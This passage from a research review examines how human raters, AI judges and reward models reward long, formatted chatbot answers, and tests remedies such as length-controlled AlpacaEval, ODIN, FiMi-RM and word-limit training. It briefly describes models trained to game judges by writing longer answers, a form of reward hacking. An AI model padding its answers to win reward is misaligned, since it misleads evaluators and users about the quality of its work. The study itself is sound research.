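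People had rewarded long words only slightly, and they almost stopped doing so. The AI reviewer kept rewarding long general words nearly as much as before. Zheng repeated the analysis with 40 random word lists, and none produced as large a decline. Reviewers still rewarded varied sentence lengths, so they had not stopped responding to style altogether.

Zheng's explanation is that elaborate prose used to take effort and so revealed something about the author, but a language model can now produce it on request. He notes that the data would look the same if reviewers' tastes had simply changed. The timing also makes it doubtful that reviewers were tired of reading AI prose. Their reward for long general words was already close to zero for the 2023 conference, whose papers predate ChatGPT's release. It had been about as low in 2020 before recovering, so the yearly figures are noisy.

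Some reviewers now use language models to write their reviews, so the reviews don't reflect a purely human standard. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), which also uses ICLR data, reports that AI-generated text is already affecting the criteria the field uses to judge papers. Reviewers' use of AI probably didn't cause the decline Zheng found, because if their models judged papers the way his AI reviewer did, their influence would have kept the reward for long words from falling.

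The ICLR reviews show that a reward for style can fade, but they are not evidence that it has faded for chatbot answers. Peer reviewers and chatbot raters both judge long texts in limited time, and both may rely on appearance when substance is hard to check. But reviewers are specialists who score a paper's scientific merit, while Arena visitors choose between two answers to their own question. Reviewers may also wonder whether an author worked hard on the prose, whereas Arena visitors know that a machine wrote both answers and that extra length took almost no effort. Headings can also help readers find their way through a text, which long words don't do.

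### Fatigue with bullets and verbosity

Software developers have long complained about chatbots' bullet points, but there is little evidence that using chatbots has changed how people judge answers. The crowdworkers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* disliked padded answers, but nobody had shown the same answers to people new to chatbots, who may dislike padding just as much.

Complaints can also be a poor guide to what people choose. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers compared human-written scientific texts with a language model's revisions meant to improve them. They tended to prefer the revisions, especially for clarity and excitement, but preferred the originals in a substantial share of cases. Yet the attitudes they described towards AI writing were generally negative. They said they spotted it by signs that included bullet lists and punctuation, but their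 guesses were not very accurate.

People may therefore object to a style when they take it as a sign of AI writing, yet still choose it when they judge the text on its own. A bulleted email from a colleague may annoy someone because it suggests that the colleague didn't write it. On Arena, every answer comes from a model, so bullets don't raise that suspicion. Readers could grow tired of the chatbot style in their daily lives while Arena voters continue to favor it.

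### Why style coefficients do not show a trend

Arena's length coefficient barely changed between 2024 and 2025, but this doesn't establish that voters' taste for length held steady, because either can change without the other.

One reason is that these coefficients measure the effect of one standard deviation. Suppose voters' response to length stays at 0.5 per unit of Arena's relative length difference. If the standard deviation of that difference is 0.5, the coefficient is 0.25. If models' answers later become more alike in length and the standard deviation falls to 0.3, the coefficient drops to 0.15, even though voters respond to length as they did before.

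A change in how length relates to quality can have a similar effect. In the made-up example from the discussion of style control, voters hardly cared about length, but the regression gave it a coefficient of 0.25 because longer answers were more complete. Suppose newer models learn to give complete answers at any length, and the correlation between length and completeness falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The estimate becomes:

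0.05 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.13

The models had learned to be brief without leaving things out, so someone comparing the two years might wrongly conclude that voters had grown tired of long answers.

Comparing Arena's early coefficients with the later French estimates from Zilinskas and colleagues would not show a trend either, because the two sites had different voters, questions and models, and the estimates come from different regressions.

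Votes on pairs of unchanged models avoid some of these problems, because those models' writing habits stay the same. Saved answers to fixed questions would be better still. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment in which people first work with a stronger or a weaker AI and then judge the same saved pairs. Each person would choose between the two answers and say whether each was acceptable.

Researchers could adapt this design to the chatbot style by giving one group an assistant that writes plain paragraphs and the other an assistant that uses headers and bullets. After a month, both groups would judge saved answers with and without formatting. The number of answers they found acceptable would show whether their standards had risen, and their choices between versions would show whether their taste had changed. Few people in samples like PRISM-X's have never used a chatbot, so the study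 could measure how further exposure changes people's judgments but not how their first exposure did.

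## Attempts to remove the reward for length and formatting

If the chatbot style is only an artifact of training, developers should be able to stop rewarding it without losing anything people value. Researchers have tried to remove this reward from benchmarks and reward models, and their before-and-after results help test this idea. However, AI judges scored most of those results, and these judges have their own style preferences.

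### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answer to each instruction with GPT-4 Turbo's own answer and estimates the probability that the model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. At first, the designers did not correct for the judge's preference for longer answers, because people had shown a similar preference in their data. Once AlpacaEval had a public leaderboard, developers could raise a model's score considerably by making it write more.

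Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected the win rate with a regression on the judge's verdicts:

P(model beats baseline) = sigmoid(model + length + instruction)

The model term is the model's strength relative to GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline. The instruction term allows for the baseline being better at some tasks than at others. The length term is a coefficient multiplied by:

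tanh(length difference / standard deviation of the difference)

The tanh function levels off, giving 0.76 for a difference of one standard deviation and 0.96 for two, so a very long answer gains little over a long one. The team estimates the win rate at equal length by setting the length term to zero. Arena's style control is similar, but this regression has a separate length coefficient for each model.

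The team tested the correction by asking models to be concise, to answer normally, or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows the win rates in that order.

| Model | Uncorrected win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9%, 50.0%, 64.3% | 41.9%, 50.0%, 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2%, 15.7%, 24.4% | 18.2%, 25.3%, 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7%, 18.3%, 24.6% | 23.0%, 23.7%, 23.2% |

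The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the increase falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. At the time, Arena did not adjust its own ranking for length. If its voters had rewarded length as strongly as the AI judge did, removing the effect of length from AlpacaEval should have reduced the agreement. The judge therefore probably rewarded length more than people did, and a developer who trained a model to score well with it would have produced longer answers than voters wanted.

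Some developers may have done this. The models that fell the most places were openly available ones trained with RLHF, while a version of GPT-4 that gave short answers rose 20 places.

### Separate scores for quality and length

Correcting a benchmark affects how models write only if developers aim for the corrected score. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) changed the reward model instead, giving it two outputs, one for quality and one for length.

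The sum of the length output and the quality output is trained to predict which answer raters preferred. One penalty pushes the length output to follow the token count and the quality output to be uncorrelated with it. Another discourages the two outputs from relying on the same internal features. Any credit for length should then end up in the length output, which the team discards before using the quality output as the reward.

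The team trained the reward model on about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a dataset that people wrote and ranked. In the test data, raters preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs.

| Measure | Ordinary reward model | *ODIN*'s quality output |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with length | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Agreement with raters, all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Agreement when raters chose the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
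| Agreement when raters chose the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

Removing the correlation reduced agreement with raters by less than one percentage point, so length had added little to the reward model's predictions of their choices. But the agreement figures imply that the quality output still scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. A reward model's scores can have no overall correlation with length and still tend to be higher for the longer of two answers, because the correlation pools answers to many different prompts, while each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt.

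The team next used both kinds of reward model to train Vicuna-7B, a small assistant whose answers averaged 220 tokens. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with those of the original Vicuna. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, models trained with *ODIN* did better in this comparison than other models with the same average length. Eight college students also preferred the *ODIN* models' answers to those of models trained with a simple penalty on length.

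The students compared models with similar average lengths and were told to value directness and brevity. Their choices therefore suggest that *ODIN* improved the content at a given length, but don't show which length people would choose. At an average of 230 tokens, the *ODIN* model did about as well as one trained on the ordinary reward on four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. It scored 34.6% on TruthfulQA, compared with 33.9% for the other model, and the other three scores differed by less than half a point.

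### Deleting formatted answers from the data

A simpler remedy is to delete formatted answers from the preference data. Zhang and colleagues compared this with a version of the two-output method that counts bold passages and list items instead of tokens. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. All figures are percentages.

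| Remedy | Prefers bold | Prefers lists | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 92.5 | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| Delete formatted answers | 49.0 | 52.5 | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |
| Two outputs | 50.5 | 53.0 | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 |

Both methods brought the preferences close to 50%, but deletion lowered all four test scores. Deletion removed 57% of the training pairs, so the reward model probably did worse because it had less training data, not because it needed the formatting.

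The two-output method needed an adjustment to work on bold text, which appeared in fewer than 2% of answers. Many training batches contained no bold text, which made the correlation unstable, and in one run the chat score fell to 84.2%. When the team grouped the pairs containing bold text and skipped the penalty for the other batches, the score recovered to 98.0%.

These results fit the training explanation, since a reward model can stop favouring bold text and lists and still give better answers higher scores. But the team had removed test pairs in which only one answer had the formatting, so the results can't show whether readers would miss the formatting if it were gone.

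### Shorter answers that won more often

*ODIN*'s penalty measures how closely reward and length follow a straight line. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduces FiMi-RM, which first learns the shape of the relationship by training a small second model to predict the reward from length alone. It then trains the reward model to give rewards that are uncorrelated with that prediction. In the paper's data, reward rose steadily up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off.

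The team used four reward models to relabel 8,000 pairs of answers, then trained Qwen2.5-7B on each set of labels with DPO. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those from the model before this training.

| Reward model | Average tokens | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 254 | 61.7% | 58.6% | 4.44 | 17.4% |
| Length penalty | 227 | 62.9% | 57.7% | 4.23 | 16.6% |
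| *ODIN* | 244 | 63.2% | 58.9% | 4.53 | 18.6% |
| FiMi-RM | 174 | 67.3% | 62.2% | 4.82 | 19.0% |

MT-Bench tests two-turn conversation, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. With FiMi-RM, answers were almost a third shorter than with the ordinary reward model and did better on every measure. They won more often even before the correction for length, although AI judges usually favour longer answers. A second model, Gemma 2 9B, also wrote much shorter answers, but its win rate rose less, from 59.8% to 61.6%.

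In this case, at least, the extra length seems to have been an artifact that added little value. Human judges would make the result more convincing, because GPT-4 may not detect the absence of details that a reader would miss.

### Training models to obey word limits

Another approach is to let the user set the length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), by a team at Meta and New York University, added a word limit to each of 802 AlpacaEval prompts, based on the shortest answer from three leading models. A 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49.3% of the time.

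To train models to keep to a limit, the team made new examples from existing preference data. Suppose raters preferred a 200-word answer to a 100-word one. With a limit of 210 words, the 200-word answer is still marked as preferred. With a limit of 150 words, it is too long, so the 100-word answer is marked as preferred instead. If raters had preferred the 100-word answer, it would stay preferred under both limits. These examples teach the model to follow a stated limit even when raters preferred the longer answer.

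With ordinary DPO, the base version of Llama 2 70B exceeded the limit in 65.8% of its answers. With the added examples, this fell to 7.1%, and the win rate, again judged by GPT-4, rose from 4.6% to 13.6%. Most of this gain came from the rule that an answer over the limit automatically lost. Among answers within the limit, the win rate was about 13.5% with ordinary DPO and 14.6% with the added examples.

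The training had little effect on quality when prompts contained no length limit. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the average answer fell from 308 words to 285 and the ordinary win rate from 25.8% to 22.7%, but the length-controlled win rate hardly changed (26.3% before training and 26.5% after).

The team also found that the same model's length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29% depending on the word limit. Either the AlpacaEval correction removes only part of the judge's length preference, or some lengths suit the questions better.

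### Developers' instructions and a terser ChatGPT

Developers can also ask for brevity in a system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message. Anthropic's 2024 prompt for Claude 3, which *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reproduces in part, told the model to "give concise responses to very simple questions" and thorough ones to complex or open-ended ones. This left the model to judge how long each answer should be. The paper's team, from Meta and New York University, knew of no systematic evaluation of such prompts at the time.

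OpenAI promised "clearer, more concise answers" in *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), its 5 May announcement of a new default model for ChatGPT. The release was also meant to reduce "overformatting" and unnecessary follow-up questions, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Instant As New Default Model With Improved Accuracy*.

The size of the reduction is uncertain. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT’s New Default Model* reports 30.2% fewer words as a general result, while Tom's Guide's *I tested GPT-5.5 Instant* gives roughly 30% "in certain scenarios". In the passage quoted by Pulse 2.0, OpenAI goes on to praise the tone of "its response", so the figure probably describes one sample answer.

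The new model also made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on high-stakes prompts in OpenAI's internal tests, eWeek reports. If this figure counts false claims per answer, some of the drop could come from making fewer claims overall. OpenAI changed accuracy, tone and personalization in the same release, so a rise in user satisfaction would not show that people liked the shorter answers. The Tom's Guide reviewer liked them and found that the model still gave detail when it made sense. A better test would randomly assign users to two versions of the same model that differed only in answer length.

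### Side effects of asking for brevity

Asking a model to be brief can change other qualities of its answers besides length. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B answer messages with and without a request for a particular style. Qwen3-8B then judged which answer showed more of a given quality. If the request had no effect on that quality, it should pick each answer about half the time.

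| Request | Judged more expert | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| "Concise" | 25.6% | 23.2% |
| "Efficient" | 37.8% | 33.8% |

Both requests shortened the answers, but "concise" reduced how expert and helpful they seemed more than the other request did. The judge, a small AI model, did not check whether the answers were correct. It may have judged answers to be more expert because they were longer, in which case the shorter ones could have been just as good.

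Cho and colleagues then tried to restore the lost quality by asking Llama 3 to be both concise and expert. The judge rated 70.9% of the answers more expert than an ordinary answer, up from 28.1%. But it rated 48.2% more concise, down from 81.2%, so the answers no longer seemed briefer than ordinary ones.

AlpacaEval's results also hint that brevity can make answers worse. When the team asked GPT-4 Turbo to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information, its win rate was only 41.9% even after the regression corrected for length, compared with 50% for its normal answers. The shorter answers may have lost useful explanation, or the regression may not have removed the whole effect of length. Mixtral lost less than one point under the same instruction, so the effect seems to depend on the model.

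### No reward for length, or the right amount of detail

Researchers disagree about what a corrected reward should do. In *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), Wang, Zhao and colleagues aim for a reward that does not depend on length at all. They call this counterfactual invariance, meaning that an answer's reward should stay the same if its length changes without changing anything else that matters.

It is hard to train a reward model directly to ignore length, because nobody has versions of every answer at different lengths. One team instead sorts answers into bands by length and penalises the reward model if the distribution of its scores differs between bands.

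This can go too far if good answers tend to be long. Suppose raters care only about completeness, which has a correlation of 0.5 with length, and both are measured in standard deviations. A reward for completeness alone gives nothing for padding, but it still has a correlation of 0.5 with length. To bring the correlation to zero, the reward has to become:

completeness − 0.5 × length

An answer that is one standard deviation more complete but two standard deviations longer now gains nothing (1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0), although these raters would prefer it. Wang and colleagues' method avoids this problem only if, as they assume, the parts of an answer that deserve reward vary independently of its length. They also propose a version that compares the bands separately among preferred and rejected answers, which lets preferred answers score higher even if they are usually longer.

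Zhao and colleagues designed FiMi-RM to achieve zero correlation, but they question whether that is the right target. They point out that people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, as many PRISM participants did.

The case for word limits rests on the stronger claim that there is no one correct length for the answer to a question. Someone who asks about the tennis player Coco Gauff might want a few sentences or several pages. The right length also depends on whether the answer will appear on a laptop or a phone, or be read aloud. A reward model that scores answers without regard to length does not solve this problem, because it does so whether the user wants one line or a report.

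The votes and ratings described earlier suggest that the target length should vary with the question and the reader. ALBM, a recent method described by Zhao and colleagues, moves in this direction by adjusting the reward to the prompt. But a prompt often doesn't show how much its writer wants to read. A word limit would make this clear, but few people are likely to state one, given that the ChatGPT users studied by Xue and colleagues rarely made requests about style.
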